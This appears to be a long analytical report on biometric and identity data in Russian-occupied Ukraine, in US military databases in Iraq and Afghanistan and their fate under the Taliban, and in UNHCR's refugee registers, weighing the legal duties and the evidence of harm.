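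There are still reasons to suspect that software plays some part. Fingerprints from hundreds of thousands of people are of little use without a program to compare them, and contact lists downloaded from phones are commonly used for link analysis, which maps connections between people. Russian police also use face recognition at home. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Moscow police had used it against a man who had protested alone in the metro. That does not show that they use it in Mariupol or Melitopol. Former soldiers have described the screens they used in the West Bank, but most witnesses to filtration were the people being screened, who saw an official holding their phone but could not see what happened to the data afterwards. A purchase contract, or testimony from an official who had worked with the database, would be much better evidence.

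### How the passport became compulsory in practice

A filtration certificate let people travel. Over the next three years a Russian passport became necessary for most other things. OHCHR and Meduza's *I took a Russian passport to live* (2025) between them give these dates for the main measures:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 4 October 2022 | Russia enacts laws annexing the Donetsk, Kherson, Luhansk and Zaporizhzhia regions |
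| 27 April 2023 | Decree 307 gives Ukrainians there until 1 July 2024 to take Russian citizenship, "legalize" their stay, or face deportation |
| March and May 2024 | New laws let the authorities take over homes they consider abandoned |
| 20 March 2025 | Decree 159 moves the deadline, already extended once, to 10 September 2025 |
| 15 December 2025 | A federal law lets officials take "abandoned" homes without a court decision |

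The occupation authorities gradually restricted health care, pensions, humanitarian aid, jobs and property ownership to people with Russian passports. Meduza reported that after the September 2025 deadline, people without one were increasingly losing access to schools and mobile phone service as well. One mother could not sue for custody of her daughter, whom her former husband was keeping in occupied territory, unless she first took Russian citizenship.

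Registration can coerce people without anyone making a threat. Suppose a man with diabetes asks for insulin at a clinic, and the clerk turns him away because he has no Russian insurance number, which he cannot get without a Russian passport. Even if the clerk dislikes the rule, the man faces the same pressure every time he needs medicine. This can happen without AI, as long as one office issues the document and enough others require it.

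Moscow said it had issued 1.5 million Russian passports by October 2023 (The Moscow Times, 2023). The figure shows how far the campaign reached but is weak evidence of loyalty. *Why do Ukrainians living under occupation obtain Russian passports?* (Мирний, November 2026) draws on human rights defenders and a young woman who had left Donetsk to argue that taking the passport under occupation is not a betrayal of Ukraine.

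Russia also treats men aged 18 to 30 who hold a Russian passport as liable for military service, and it has run five conscription campaigns in the occupied territory since October 2023. A 21-year-old from the Zaporizhzhia region told OHCHR that he took a passport to move around, was then told to register with the military, and fled.

### Foreigners in their own towns

OHCHR believes that most residents who had not taken Russian citizenship had left by December 2025, but some evidently remain. Ukrainian military intelligence said in October 2026 that the occupation authorities classify them as "foreign citizens" and apply Russian migration law to them (Moroziuk, 2026, *Russia intensifies pressure on occupied Ukrainians without Russian passports, military intelligence says*). РБК-Україна's *Операція "Нелегал-2026"* (2026) reports that Russian police and the FSB security service carried out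 a new stage of the "Illegal-2026" operation in the first ten days of October. The classification matches the decrees and OHCHR's findings, but the account of the October operation relies more heavily on Ukraine, a party to the war.

Russia also keeps a register of "controlled persons", foreigners it accuses of breaking residence rules or holding invalid papers. ZMINA's *Russia violates international humanitarian law with mass property seizures of Ukrainians* quotes the organisation's advocacy director, Alena Lunova, as saying that Russia can add Ukrainians in occupied territory to this register if they have neither a Russian passport nor a foreign resident's permit.

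One woman's loss of her flat in Donetsk shows how these rules reinforce one another. In January 2025 the authorities labelled the flat potentially abandoned, although her sister lived there and the bills were paid. Owners have 30 days to appear in person, and in practice only holders of Russian passports can register property. When the woman tried to travel there, border guards at Sheremetyevo airport refused her entry and banned her for 20 years on unexplained security grounds. She confirmed the ban by finding her name on a list published by Belarus. A Russian court then gave the flat to the city. OHCHR has counted more than 38,000 notices labelling property potentially abandoned, over a third of them in Mariupol, and at least 6,156 homes that the authorities later registered as abandoned.

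### What the court decided on 9 July 2025

The European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had effective control of the occupied areas and was also responsible for the acts of the separatist forces. Russia therefore could not blame filtration on the Donetsk authorities, whose men staffed many of the sites. The court found beyond reasonable doubt that filtration was a systematic practice, which officials in Moscow must have approved, and that it violated the right to private life.

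The court reached this result at the first step of the privacy test, which requires a legal basis. It held that the general power to make rules under Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention is not enough. The occupier must use that power to make specific rules on how officials may search people, how long they may keep the data, who may see it and when they must destroy it. Russia had taken no part in this stage of the case and supplied no such rules. The judgment therefore leaves open how much data an occupier could collect if it published rules and defended them in court.

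The court was more definite about political views, and it treats data that reveal them as especially sensitive. Russia's ambassador to the UN had told the Security Council that looking for fighters among arriving civilians was normal for any army, and that Ukrainians had gone through "registration, not filtration". The court cited the questions about opinions in rejecting this explanation, and said that officials had screened civilians, including children, for pro-Ukrainian views. It also found that Russia had failed to protect people in occupied territory from discrimination based on their political opinions and national origin.

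The ruling covers events only up to 16 September 2022, six months after Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe. The court did not rule on the passport decrees because they came later, but it cited the threat of deportation as a sign that Russia intended the displacement of Ukrainians to last. The Kremlin called the judgment "null and void".

### The oath and the threat of deportation

Article 45 of the Hague Regulations forbids an occupier to compel the inhabitants to swear allegiance to it. New Russian citizens take an oath, so the only real dispute is whether they are compelled to. Russia could argue that they are not, because decree 307 let Ukrainians stay on as registered foreigners. But OHCHR interprets Article 45 as also covering indirect pressure to take the occupier's citizenship. This reading is persuasive here because the services withheld from people without Russian passports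 include medical care, which an occupier must ensure for the whole population whatever papers they hold. Residents who would have applied for a Russian passport without this pressure have not suffered a breach of Article 45, but the authorities have made it almost impossible to tell who they are.

Citizenship also raises a question about who is protected, because the Fourth Geneva Convention does not protect the occupying power's own nationals (EJIL:Talk!). If a passport taken under pressure made someone a Russian national for this purpose, Russia could reduce the number of protected persons by issuing more passports. OHCHR rejects that result and treats conscripting new passport holders as a breach of the ban on forcing protected persons into the occupier's army.

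Article 49 of the Convention prohibits forcible transfers within occupied territory and deportations out of it, whatever the motive. The occupier may temporarily evacuate an area if the safety of the population or imperative military reasons demand it, but must bring people home once the fighting there ends. Unlawful deportation is a grave breach and therefore a war crime. The prohibition applies most clearly when soldiers physically remove someone. OHCHR has documented 104 such cases since February 2022, including that of a school principal who resigned rather than teach the Russian curriculum. In April 2024, armed men drove him and his wife to the border with Georgia, where the authorities deported them.

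Article 49 can also cover people who leave without being ordered to, if the occupier has left them no genuine choice, but these cases are harder and have to be judged person by person. The European court went further for the first months of the war, finding that violence and fear had forced out even people whom no soldier had ordered to leave. That reasoning needs more care when applied to the passport campaign, because the pressure was slower and people left for several reasons at once. A man who leaves because he cannot get insulin has a strong claim, while a student who would have gone to university in Poland anyway does not. Many of the people OHCHR interviewed before the first deadline named the threat of deportation as a main reason for leaving, but its interviews include few residents who were content to stay.

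### Why annexation does not change the rules

Russia responds that the four regions and Crimea are Russian territory. On that view, residents with Russian passports are ordinary citizens, those without are foreigners whom any state may ask to regularise their stay, and the law of occupation applies to neither group. If the territorial claim were right, much of the rest would follow, although human rights law would still apply.

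The first step is wrong because whether territory is occupied depends on who controls it and whether its sovereign agreed, and Russia's parliament cannot change either fact by passing a law. Article 47 of the Convention expressly states that annexation does not deprive protected persons of its benefits. Otherwise an occupier could escape its duties by annexing the land. The UN General Assembly condemned the annexation of the four regions on 12 October 2022. ODIHR's *Ninth Interim Report on reported violations of international humanitarian law* (2026), from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, also treats the annexations as having no legal effect.

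If annexation has no legal effect, a passport issued because of it should not count against its holder in Ukraine either. Ukrainian officials have sometimes held such passports against people. An 18-year-old who had fled to avoid conscription told OHCHR that a guard at a Ukrainian embassy sent him away in January 2025 because he had a Russian passport. In September 2025 a Ukrainian court refused to recognise a birth in Crimea because the hospital's records listed the mother's Russian passport, which she had needed to get medical care. An appeal court overturned the decision, but until then the child had no birth certificate.

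## Military biometric databases in Iraq and Afghanistan, and who inherited them

The United States collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from more than five million people in Iraq and Afghanistan before it withdrew its army from Iraq in 2011 and from Afghanistan in 2021. It took the Iraqi records home and kept them. In Afghanistan it had also paid for databases that belonged to the Afghan government, and in August 2021 the Taliban captured the ministries that used them.

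### Identity dominance

Insurgents in Iraq wore no uniform, and a man released by one unit could give another unit a different name a week later. John Woodward, who ran the Pentagon's Biometrics Management Office from 2003 to 2005, coined the term "identity dominance" for the solution, which was to hold enough fingerprints and iris scans for soldiers to recognise anyone they had met before. *Why does the US still retain the biometrics of millions of Iraqis?* (2023), an investigation by Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, puts the cost of this effort at more than $3.5 billion between 2004 and 2012.

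The programme began at military bases. Route Fifty's *Biometrics on the front line* (2004) reported that troops in Iraq had about 100 scanners, which they used for hiring Iraqi workers, guarding bases and tracking detainees. Then a bomb killed 22 people in a base dining hall in Mosul, and investigators suspected that a suicide bomber had got inside. The Pentagon responded with badges for base workers that guards would check electronically, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD prepares biometric ID system for U.S. bases in Iraq*.

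Away from the bases, soldiers relied mainly on two devices. The Biometrics Automated Toolset (BAT), first used in detention centres, was a laptop with a fingerprint scanner, an iris scanner, a camera and a card printer. The Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment (HIIDE) was small enough to carry on patrol. Both sent data to the Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS), a central database that the Pentagon set up in 2004 and keeps in West Virginia. Its software compared new fingerprints and irises with those already on file, and soldiers could load watch lists back onto the handheld devices.

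### The badges of Fallujah

American troops retook Fallujah from insurgents in November 2004, after most civilians had fled. In December, the top Marine commander in Iraq, Lieutenant General John Sattler, announced that his forces would scan the fingerprints and irises of returning residents, according to Dawn's *US to use biometric scans in Fallujah* (2004).

*3/4 monitors population from B.A.T. cave* (Robbins, 2005), an article for the Marines' own news service, described the procedure. People with the new badge passed through one of the checkpoints on the roads into the city, and Marines turned away anyone with no papers. People who had only an Iraqi identity card went to a wooden hut, where Marines took thumbprints, iris scans and personal details, sent them to an FBI database and issued a paper pass. One battalion processed more than 200 people a day, most of them men of military age.

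Two years later another battalion was still renewing the badges. The 2nd Marine Division's *High tech ID system sniffs out hidden threats* states that cooperation was not mandatory, but this is hard to call consent, since it also quotes a corporal saying that residents needed a badge even to reach the other side of Fallujah. A guard who scanned a resident's iris could see their job, home and past detentions, and whether they had associated with anyone involved in terrorism. One Marine said that if the badge number showed a threat, "we take them in."

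### One enrolment, several uses

Suppose a baker returning to Fallujah in the spring of 2005 gives his fingerprints for the badge he needs to get home. Two years later he applies for work in a base kitchen, and the clerk who scans his fingers finds the Fallujah record and a note that soldiers once held him overnight in a roundup. Meanwhile, analysts searching the database for fingerprints lifted from bomb parts find a match to the baker, because the bomb-maker used an oil tin from his shop. The match is correct, but it could still put him on a watch list, and the next guard who scans him would then arrest him.

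The army also took biometrics from people who had asked it for help. Kingsbury (2008), in *The U.S. Army Ramps Up Biometrics to ID Baghdad Residents*, found that recipients of small business grants were in the same classified database as detainees.

In eastern Afghanistan, soldiers and police enrolled people at checkpoints and in bazaars. *Biometric Enabled Intelligence in Regional Command East*, published by the US National Defense University's press, explains that an earlier enrolment in another district marked a person as a "mobile actor", who could then be questioned, searched or detained. The method might catch a travelling bomb-maker, but it would also pick out lorry drivers and seasonal labourers.

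The database in West Virginia came to hold records on nearly three million Iraqis, about a tenth of the population, and at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan. Commanders in Afghanistan had wanted far more. An American military guide instructed them to enrol everyone living in their area, and the journalist Annie Jacobsen reports in *First Platoon* that the Pentagon aimed for 80% of Afghans.

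The US Government Accountability Office's *DOD Biometrics and Forensics* (2017) credits biometrics and forensic work with helping the military capture or kill 1,700 people since 2008, refuse 92,000 entry to bases and place 213,000 on a watch list. These totals cover operations worldwide. They support Woodward's claim that the programme saved lives, but do not show how many of the 92,000 were dangerous or how many lost a job because of a record like the baker's. Jacobsen told Context that troops had gathered the data haphazardly and with almost no oversight.

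### What became of the Iraqi records

A 2005 Pentagon policy provided for keeping biometrics "indefinitely in support of the War on Terrorism". In 2023, Context found that the Iraqi records were still in West Virginia, in a system built to share data with American immigration and police agencies. Indefinite storage would fail the European Court of Human Rights' requirement for a time limit, though the court has no power over the United States.

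Some of the data also stayed in Iraq. In 2004 the United States started a parallel database for the Iraqi government, which used it to screen police recruits and digitise fingerprints from 280,000 criminal records. A contractor who worked on the database said the Iraqis never managed to run it entirely on their own. In 2022 the Pentagon was still seeking companies to help maintain the interior ministry's databases.

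American soldiers detained Houssam Azzam in Fallujah in 2004, when he was 17. He says they detained him only for joining peaceful protests. The photograph the soldiers took still appears on an official's screen whenever he passes through Baghdad airport. It is unclear how the photograph got there, but his case suggests that American records reached Iraqi officials.

Lieutenant Colonel Velliquette, who managed the American biometric programme in Iraq, warned in 2007 that the database could "become a hit list if it gets in the wrong hands", according to *Iraqi Biometric Identification System*, a page by the American privacy organisation EPIC. South Carolina Public Radio (2010) reported that some Iraqis feared a handover would expose people who had worked for the Americans or help officials settle sectarian scores. The public record contains no proven case of an Iraqi killed because of these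 files.

### The Afghan databases in August 2021

The Afghan case is more complicated because several bodies owned the data. Human Rights Watch interviewed 22 people, among them six judges, three UN staff and two American officers, and published its findings in March 2022 as *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*. It examined six systems:

| System | Main contents | Evidence of Taliban access |
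|---|---|---|
| National identity card (e-Tazkira) | Biometrics, relatives, religion, ethnicity, profession | The Taliban government still issues the cards |
| Army and police payroll (APPS) | Pay, addresses, relatives, guarantors, linked biometrics | Witnesses contradict each other |
| Afghan biometric database (AABIS) | Biometrics of soldiers, police and criminal suspects | Unknown in 2022; later testimony of matches |
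| Intelligence service payroll | Similar details on intelligence staff | One former official said the Taliban seized equipment |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, families, home addresses, cars | The judges believe so; nobody has confirmed it |
| US military database (ABIS) | At least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Central copy is in the United States; the Taliban reportedly captured some handheld devices |

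The payroll system for the Afghan army and police caused the most alarm. The United States paid for it in 2016 to stop payroll fraud, and by 2021 it held about half a million records, according to FindBiometrics. PBS's *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban* reports that each record had more than 40 fields and that users could query fingerprints, irises and faces in a linked database. Ministry staff told Human Rights Watch that the payroll system also listed two people who had vouched for each recruit, with their addresses and family ties. For half a million recruits, that would add up to a million more people, many of them civilians.

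Accounts conflict on whether the Taliban obtained the database. One former official told a journalist that they had. A former government adviser, citing technology officers at both ministries and a senior employee of the company that ran the system, told Human Rights Watch that staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell. They believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country. The second account is more specific and draws on people who used the system, but it reached Human Rights Watch second-hand, and neither Washington nor the company confirmed it.

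Accounts of the captured HIIDE devices differ too. FindBiometrics' sources said the devices could access only limited information, such as local watch lists. The two American officers said each device could store several thousand profiles, including those of Afghans working on nearby American projects, and that these profiles included the agency that employed them. A list of that size would be dangerous in a single district, even though it would be a small part of the central database.

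Some Afghans had anticipated this. Five of the six judges had hidden their profession when they applied for the national card, and a former deputy commander had registered as a farmer. In 2016 and 2017 journalists reported that Taliban fighters were stopping buses, checking passengers with biometric scanners and killing those they identified as members of the security forces. The donors therefore had years to plan for the loss of the databases.

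### What the Taliban have done with the data

The reprisals themselves are well established. Human Rights Watch documented 47 killings or enforced disappearances of former members of the security forces in the eleven weeks after the takeover. Lighthouse Reports' *Hunted by the Taliban* (2025) verified at least 110 killings since 2023, each with two independent sources. The UN mission recorded four more killings and 14 arbitrary arrests between July and September 2026, according to the Afghan news site Afghan Paper. The Taliban, who declared an amnesty in 2021, blame such deaths on private feuds. Revenge for military service does not explain every attack. The gunmen in two of the recent killings were unknown, and EUAA's *Motives and victim profiles* describes officials who extort ransoms from the families of former government employees.

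It is harder to establish how the Taliban found these people. The best early evidence comes from a former military commander the Taliban held for 12 days in November 2021. He told Human Rights Watch that they scanned his fingers and irises with a HIIDE, a device he knew from his training, and threatened to kill him if it confirmed that he had served. It found no match, and they let him go. His account is good evidence that the Taliban were attempting biometric searches. It also suggests that this device had no working copy of the Afghan army's records, since a commander should have been in them. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* drew a similarly cautious conclusion.

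Stronger testimony came in February 2023 in *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed*, a report by SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. Fox News' *Taliban using fingerprints, gun records to track down Afghans who assisted US* quotes a former Afghan intelligence officer in that report as saying that the Taliban took fingerprints and arrested people whose prints matched, including many former soldiers, police and intelligence staff. SIGAR had also received reports that the Taliban were summoning former employees to open government servers, but it could not establish whether anyone had wiped those servers. The Fox reporter added that the scanners came from the Afghan forces and had no link to the American database.

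This evidence makes it likely that biometric matches have led to arrests, but it rests heavily on one unnamed officer. No public case links the killing of a named victim after August 2021 to a match in an abandoned database. A judge known for work on domestic violence told Human Rights Watch that Taliban members went to her mother's house, whose address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court's system. Other judges passed on a report that fingerprints had exposed a colleague at a passport office in Bamiyan. Both accounts are plausible, but a neighbour or a former clerk could have supplied the same information.

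The Taliban also had simpler methods. General Besmullah Taban, a former head of criminal investigations, told SIGAR that the Taban family home was visited by Taliban asking for his gun, because official records showed who held which weapon. Three former special forces soldiers told Lighthouse Reports that the Taliban had tortured them for colleagues' contact details. They asked one man about a particular colleague, who was dead by the time the man was released. In EUAA's *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces*, Professor de Jong observes that cleaners, drivers and guards often came from the area where they worked, so local people already knew whom they had worked for. According to Privacy International's *Afghanistan*, the Taliban had reportedly set up road checkpoints before the takeover to look for voter registration stickers.

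In February 2022 a British soldier accidentally released details of more than 18,000 Afghans who had worked for British forces. EUAA cites a survey of 350 people affected by the leak, who attributed 49 killings of relatives or former colleagues to it. Asylos' *Afghanistan* (2025), a compilation for asylum lawyers, notes that the survey did not record who the killers were. Whether or not the Taliban ever used the list, fear of it has changed how people live, as fear of the biometric databases has, and many of those on it move house repeatedly.

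### Which duties applied on withdrawal

Iraq was formally under occupation from 2003 until 28 June 2004, when an interim government took office and foreign troops stayed with its consent. Most of the enrolment happened after that, including the whole Fallujah badge scheme. A lawyer could argue that Marines who controlled every road into the city were in fact occupying it, and one of the Marines issuing badges in 2007 still referred to "the occupation here". But because the occupation had formally ended, the Pentagon had a ready answer to anyone who relied on the Geneva rules.

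Those rules would have settled little anyway, because they do not expressly govern what a departing army does with files it has made for itself. The United States could therefore keep its Iraqi database without breaching any specific article on withdrawal, and Iraq had no clear right to demand it.

For most of the war in Afghanistan, foreign forces were there with the government's consent, so occupation law mostly did not apply. Human Rights Watch relies instead on Article 17 of the ICCPR, which the UN Human Rights Committee reads as requiring effective measures to keep private information from people not authorized to receive it. Leaving the Taliban a scanner that held biometric data is hard to reconcile with that duty.

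The duty is hard to enforce. The United States denies that the treaty binds it abroad. The payroll and identity systems belonged to the Afghan state, so the duty to protect them passed, together with any servers left behind, to the Taliban as the de facto authority. The donors had paid for systems they did not legally control, in a country without a data protection law. They would have needed the Afghan government's agreement to wipe its national register, and that government collapsed before anyone publicly settled the question. When Human Rights Watch asked the United States, the EU, the World Bank and others what precautions they had taken, only one company replied, and it did not want its answer published.

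### Keeping the records or deleting them

The case for keeping records is strongest for the national identity card, because wiping the register in 2021 would have made things worse for Afghans now returning from abroad. Afghanistan had issued 18.3 million electronic cards by October 2026, but millions of returnees still struggle to get one because of cost, distance or missing documents (McConvey, 2026, *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers*).

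Investigators also need old evidence, because a fingerprint from a bomb can identify its maker years later. Detention records may be a former prisoner's only proof that an army held him, and Afghan soldiers seeking visas may need pay records to show that they served. But proof of service is also dangerous. One special forces soldier had a letter from an American captain that praised his work and warned that he and his family would face "substantial risk" if anyone identified them.

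The case for deletion is stronger where a hostile successor is likely and the data would let it find particular people. Starting in the week the enemy arrives is too late, because erasing a database requires passwords, staff and someone with the authority to order it, all of which may disappear with the government.

Sending the payroll servers abroad, if that happened, was a sensible compromise. It kept the evidence and removed the immediate danger, though it left a foreign government holding files on half a million Afghans. Soldiers could have erased the profiles stored on the handheld devices without losing the data they had already sent to West Virginia. For the identity card, the donors could have insisted years earlier on leaving out profession, religion, ethnicity and tribal links. None of these is needed to confirm who someone is, and the judges who lied on their forms had already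 kept one of them off their records.

There is more time to sort the Iraqi records. Salam Khalid, who had to give his biometrics to enter Fallujah in 2005, wants the United States to hand them over or destroy them, since its forces no longer control the city. A handover could give Iraqi officials a list of everyone who worked for the Americans, which people feared in 2010. The Pentagon can still make a case for keeping prints from bomb sites and the files of people it has specific reason to suspect. That case no longer applies to people who only sought a badge, a job or a grant, and the Pentagon could delete their records without touching the rest.

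## UNHCR's biometric registers and the governments that want access

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, held biometrics on 15.7 million people in its main database at the end of 2023, up from 8.8 million in 2019, according to Loiselle's *UNHCR and Biometrics*. That is about three times as many people as the United States enrolled in Iraq and Afghanistan. UNHCR collects this data to protect refugees and distribute aid, and it has no police or army. But it works in each country with the permission of a government that has both, and governments have repeatedly asked for its records or taken over registration.

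### PRIMES, BIMS and IrisGuard

UNHCR first used iris scans on a large scale in 2002, when it scanned Afghans returning from Pakistan so that nobody could collect return assistance twice. Its registration tools now belong to a platform called PRIMES (Population Registration and Identity Management EcoSystem). In PRIMES, proGres stores each family's case file, and the Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS) has been the main biometric tool since 2015. According to UNHCR, BIMS records ten fingerprints, images of both irises and a photograph of the face.

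In the Middle East, UNHCR also uses an iris system from IrisGuard, which it expanded during the Syrian refugee crisis to prevent double registration and to check the identity of people collecting aid. UNHCR's head of biometrics, Sam Jefferies, said in a July 2026 talk that one or both systems operate in more than 95 countries, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances*.

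Deduplication on this scale needs very low error rates. UNHCR registers an average of 100,000 refugees a month, according to its AI Approach (UNHCR, 2025). If the software compared each of them with 15.7 million stored records, it would make about 1.6 trillion comparisons a month. A false match rate of one in a million would then produce about 1.6 million wrong matches, and reducing that to 16 would take a rate of one in 100 billion. Such a rate is conceivable if the software compares ten fingerprints and two irises, because a stranger whose print resembles somebody's on one finger will rarely have similar prints on the others.

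### The case for biometrics

Many refugees have no papers, and a paper card from an aid agency is easy to lose, sell or forge. In 2015, after enrolling 17,000 refugees in a pilot in Malawi, UNHCR argued that biometrics stop people from losing their identity or having it stolen. Olivier Mzaliwa, a Congolese refugee, told the agency, "I can be someone now." Reliable identification is also useful outside the camp. The Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report* describes refugees without recognised papers struggling to register a SIM card or open a bank account.

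The best evidence on fraud comes from Uganda. In early 2018 Ugandan officials faced allegations that they had inflated refugee numbers, and donors wanted to know how many people their money was feeding. To regain their trust, the government agreed to check the whole refugee population again, and UNHCR supplied BIMS for the work. The old records listed about 1.4 million refugees, and by the end of the year staff had verified about 1.1 million. The difference of 300,000 is a poor measure of fraud, because some people had gone home, moved away or missed the exercise. Still, the new count gave aid agencies a much better basis for ordering food, and clerks could no longer register an invented refugee without a real person's fingerprints.

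Loiselle accepts these benefits but adds that UNHCR had other reasons to adopt biometrics. Voluntary contributions make up about 85% of its budget, and UNHCR staff wrote in 2008 that iris scanning had helped secure donors' confidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments that resettle refugees also wanted to screen them more closely.

Under a 2019 agreement, UNHCR gives the US Department of Homeland Security the biometric data of refugees it proposes for resettlement in the United States. The department may keep the data for 75 years, even if the United States rejects the refugee or the refugee withdraws. Loiselle doubts that storing the data this long, for purposes that include crime prevention, is compatible with UNHCR's own data policy. A refugee who asks to live in the United States could reasonably accept a security check, but keeping the fingerprints of someone the country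 turned away is much harder to justify.

### Fewer clerks and more face recognition

Donors cut UNHCR's funding drastically in 2025, so it has fewer staff to register people. Jefferies said in July 2026 that UNHCR would have to do more online. The agency plans to add face recognition to its Digital Gateway, an underfunded portal through which refugees would register and book appointments. It would use face recognition for periodic remote checks on families, and may also use it to find duplicate registrations.

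Remote checks and deduplication carry very different risks. A remote check is a one-to-one comparison that could spare a family a day's journey to an office. However, it would exclude families without a suitable phone and reject some children whose photographs are out of date.

Faces would be much less reliable than fingerprints and irises for finding duplicate registrations. Even at about one false match in 530 million comparisons, the rate the best system achieved on police mugshots, checking 100,000 newcomers a month against the whole register would produce about 3,000 false matches, and UNHCR would need staff to review them. Searching only the records of the country where a person registers would avoid most of these, but would miss anyone who had already registered in a neighbouring country.

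UNHCR also wants to put refugees' face data in a QR code on their documents, so that an official could check the holder with a phone and no internet connection. The data has to be very small to fit. Innovatrics, which sells face recognition software and helped sponsor the workshop where Jefferies spoke, tested how shrinking the data affects its own algorithm, at a false match rate of one in a million. With identity card photographs, the share of genuine holders whom the software failed to recognise rose from 1.66% to as much as 3.61%, and a clerk would have to check those people instead.

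### UNHCR's own rules on data

UNHCR, which is exempt from most national data protection laws, adopted its main policy on refugees' data in 2015. The policy requires a specified and legitimate purpose, limits data to what is necessary for that purpose, and gives refugees the right to see and correct their records. UNHCR may transfer data to a government or another outside body only if the recipient protects it to a comparable standard.

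The 2015 policy also requires UNHCR to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of possible harm, before it starts a new system or data-sharing arrangement that may put refugees' data at risk, particularly a large or repeated one. A separate confidentiality rule bars staff from giving information on individual cases to the authorities of the country a refugee fled. This is the most important rule for people who fled their own government, but it does not bind a host government that has its own copy of the data, as became clear after the 2018 joint registration in Bangladesh.

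UNHCR's rules on consent are less clear. Guidance from 2018 lets a refugee refuse biometrics on legitimate grounds and identify herself in another way. Yet the 2015 policy and its guidance recognise that someone with no other source of food cannot consent freely, and in that case they let UNHCR process her data on another basis, such as her vital interests or the agency's mandate. Loiselle objects that this makes consent hollow. UNHCR could answer that relying on its mandate is more honest than collecting signatures from hungry people. But changing the legal basis leaves the hungry person with no choice, and the policy gives no details of another way to identify her.

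In 2016 UN auditors checked how staff applied the policy in five countries and found that staff in all five had limited knowledge of it. During registration, staff told refugees less than the policy required, especially about which outsiders could see their data. UNHCR adopted a general policy on data protection and privacy in 2022.

### What UNHCR does with AI

The AI Approach of August 2025 lists tools that UNHCR is designing, building or already using. Most of them, such as an assistant for drafting reports and a system for forecasting displacement, make no decisions about individuals. Staff in Bangladesh used an internal assistant called SHAPE to draft their strategy for 2026 to 2029 and had people check its output, according to a July 2026 explainer (UNHCR 2026). In the same explainer, UNHCR warns that giving AI access to internal systems could leak details that put refugees' lives in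 danger, such as their religion or reasons for seeking asylum.

Two tools come closer to decisions on individuals. The first looks for the stages at which cases get stuck in refugee status determination, the procedure by which UNHCR decides whether someone is a refugee in countries where the government does not. UNHCR says the tool is "not aimed at automating eligibility decisions". The second is software that UNHCR wants for transcribing the interviews. UNHCR holds about 25,000 a year, averaging three hours each, and expects the software to save up to an hour on each. Typing less would also let interviewers pay more attention to applicants. But decision-makers often treat inconsistent dates as a sign of lying, and a transcription error could create an inconsistency, so applicants should hear the transcript read back before anyone relies on it.

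The second tool searches registration, aid and resettlement data for anomalies that may mean a refugee has misrepresented something. Its limits are vaguer than the first tool's. A shared phone, a shared address or a similar story can have an innocent explanation, such as neighbours fleeing on the same night. UNHCR promises impact assessments, tests for bias and people "in command" of its AI. A family flagged by the software would also need to know, and have a chance to explain, before losing aid or a resettlement place.

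### Kenyan citizens in the refugee database

UNHCR began registering refugees in Kenya with biometrics in the late 2000s. The government wanted to run registration itself, and UNHCR handed it over in 2016. Kenya then added data from UNHCR's database to its national register of persons. Loiselle, citing a report by the Kenyan organisation Haki na Sheria, writes that about 40,000 people on the refugee register turned out to be Kenyan citizens. Many came from the poor, drought-stricken area around the camps, where registering as a refugee was a way to get food.

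Some of them had been children at the time. When they turned 18 and applied for a national identity card, officials refused them because their fingerprints were in the refugee database. Without the card they had trouble working, studying or travelling in their own country.

The matching software correctly found that the applicant and the child on the refugee register were the same person. Officials then concluded that the person must be foreign, though a fingerprint does not show nationality. A birth certificate or the parents' identity cards would have been far better evidence. The adults who claimed to be refugees had given false information, but a seven-year-old whose mother took her to register had not. UNHCR could have reduced the damage by flagging, when it passed the records on, which ones it had never checked for nationality.

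### Lebanon's demand for data on Syrians

In May 2015 Lebanon told UNHCR to stop registering Syrians. It later demanded the files the agency already had, including dates of arrival, partly to separate Syrians it accepted as refugees from those it considered economic migrants. In August 2023 UNHCR agreed to give basic biographical data to General Security, the Lebanese agency that controls foreigners' entry and residence. In return Lebanon promised not to use the data in ways contrary to international law, and repeated its commitment not to send people back to persecution. Lebanese officials later complained that the data did not include arrival dates.

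That spring, Lebanese soldiers had deported Syrians, including some registered with UNHCR, to Syria. An impact assessment would have had to address whether a government that had just done this would keep its promise, and how UNHCR would find out if it did not. UNHCR reduced the possible harm by limiting the fields it shared, but it could not monitor what General Security did with the names and had little prospect of getting them back.

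### Iraq takes over the papers

Iraq used to require refugees to hold a UNHCR certificate, and UNHCR warned that those without one risked deportation. The interior ministry has gradually taken on more of the work of registering and documenting refugees under a 1971 refugee law. Since 26 April 2026, UNHCR has registered newcomers first in central and southern Iraq, Kirkuk and Ninewa, then sent basic information on the family to a ministry committee and booked them an appointment there. According to UNHCR's help site, the committee takes its own photographs, fingerprints and iris scans, carries out a security check and issues the only official document. UNHCR still does the initial registration, although Biometric Update describes Iraq as taking over registration from the agency.

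Refugees gain something from this, because a ministry card gives them legal status and access to schools and clinics. At the end of 2025 only 35% of refugees registered in these areas had government documents, according to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Iraq* (2026). The committee also promises never to share personal data with the country of origin.

The slip that UNHCR hands out under the new procedure is not an identity document. A family that misses the ministry appointment without a valid reason, and that neither office can reach, loses its file at both and may then face detention and deportation. A changed phone number could be enough to cause this. The effect is limited for now because the April procedure does not cover the Kurdistan Region, where nearly 80% of the 351,000 refugees in Iraq live (Salar, 2026, *Iraq Hosts 351,000 Refugees and Asylum-Seekers*).

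### Malaysia stops registration

Malaysia has never joined the 1951 Refugee Convention and treats asylum seekers as illegal migrants. UNHCR registered them for decades, and its register held about 214,000 people at the end of 2025 (UNHCR, *Annual Results Report 2025 Malaysia*, 2026). In 2017 a deputy home minister asked UNHCR for its whole database, which then covered about 150,000 people, because he feared that Islamic State militants were obtaining refugee cards (Biometric Update, *Malaysia asks UNHCR for refugee biometric data*).

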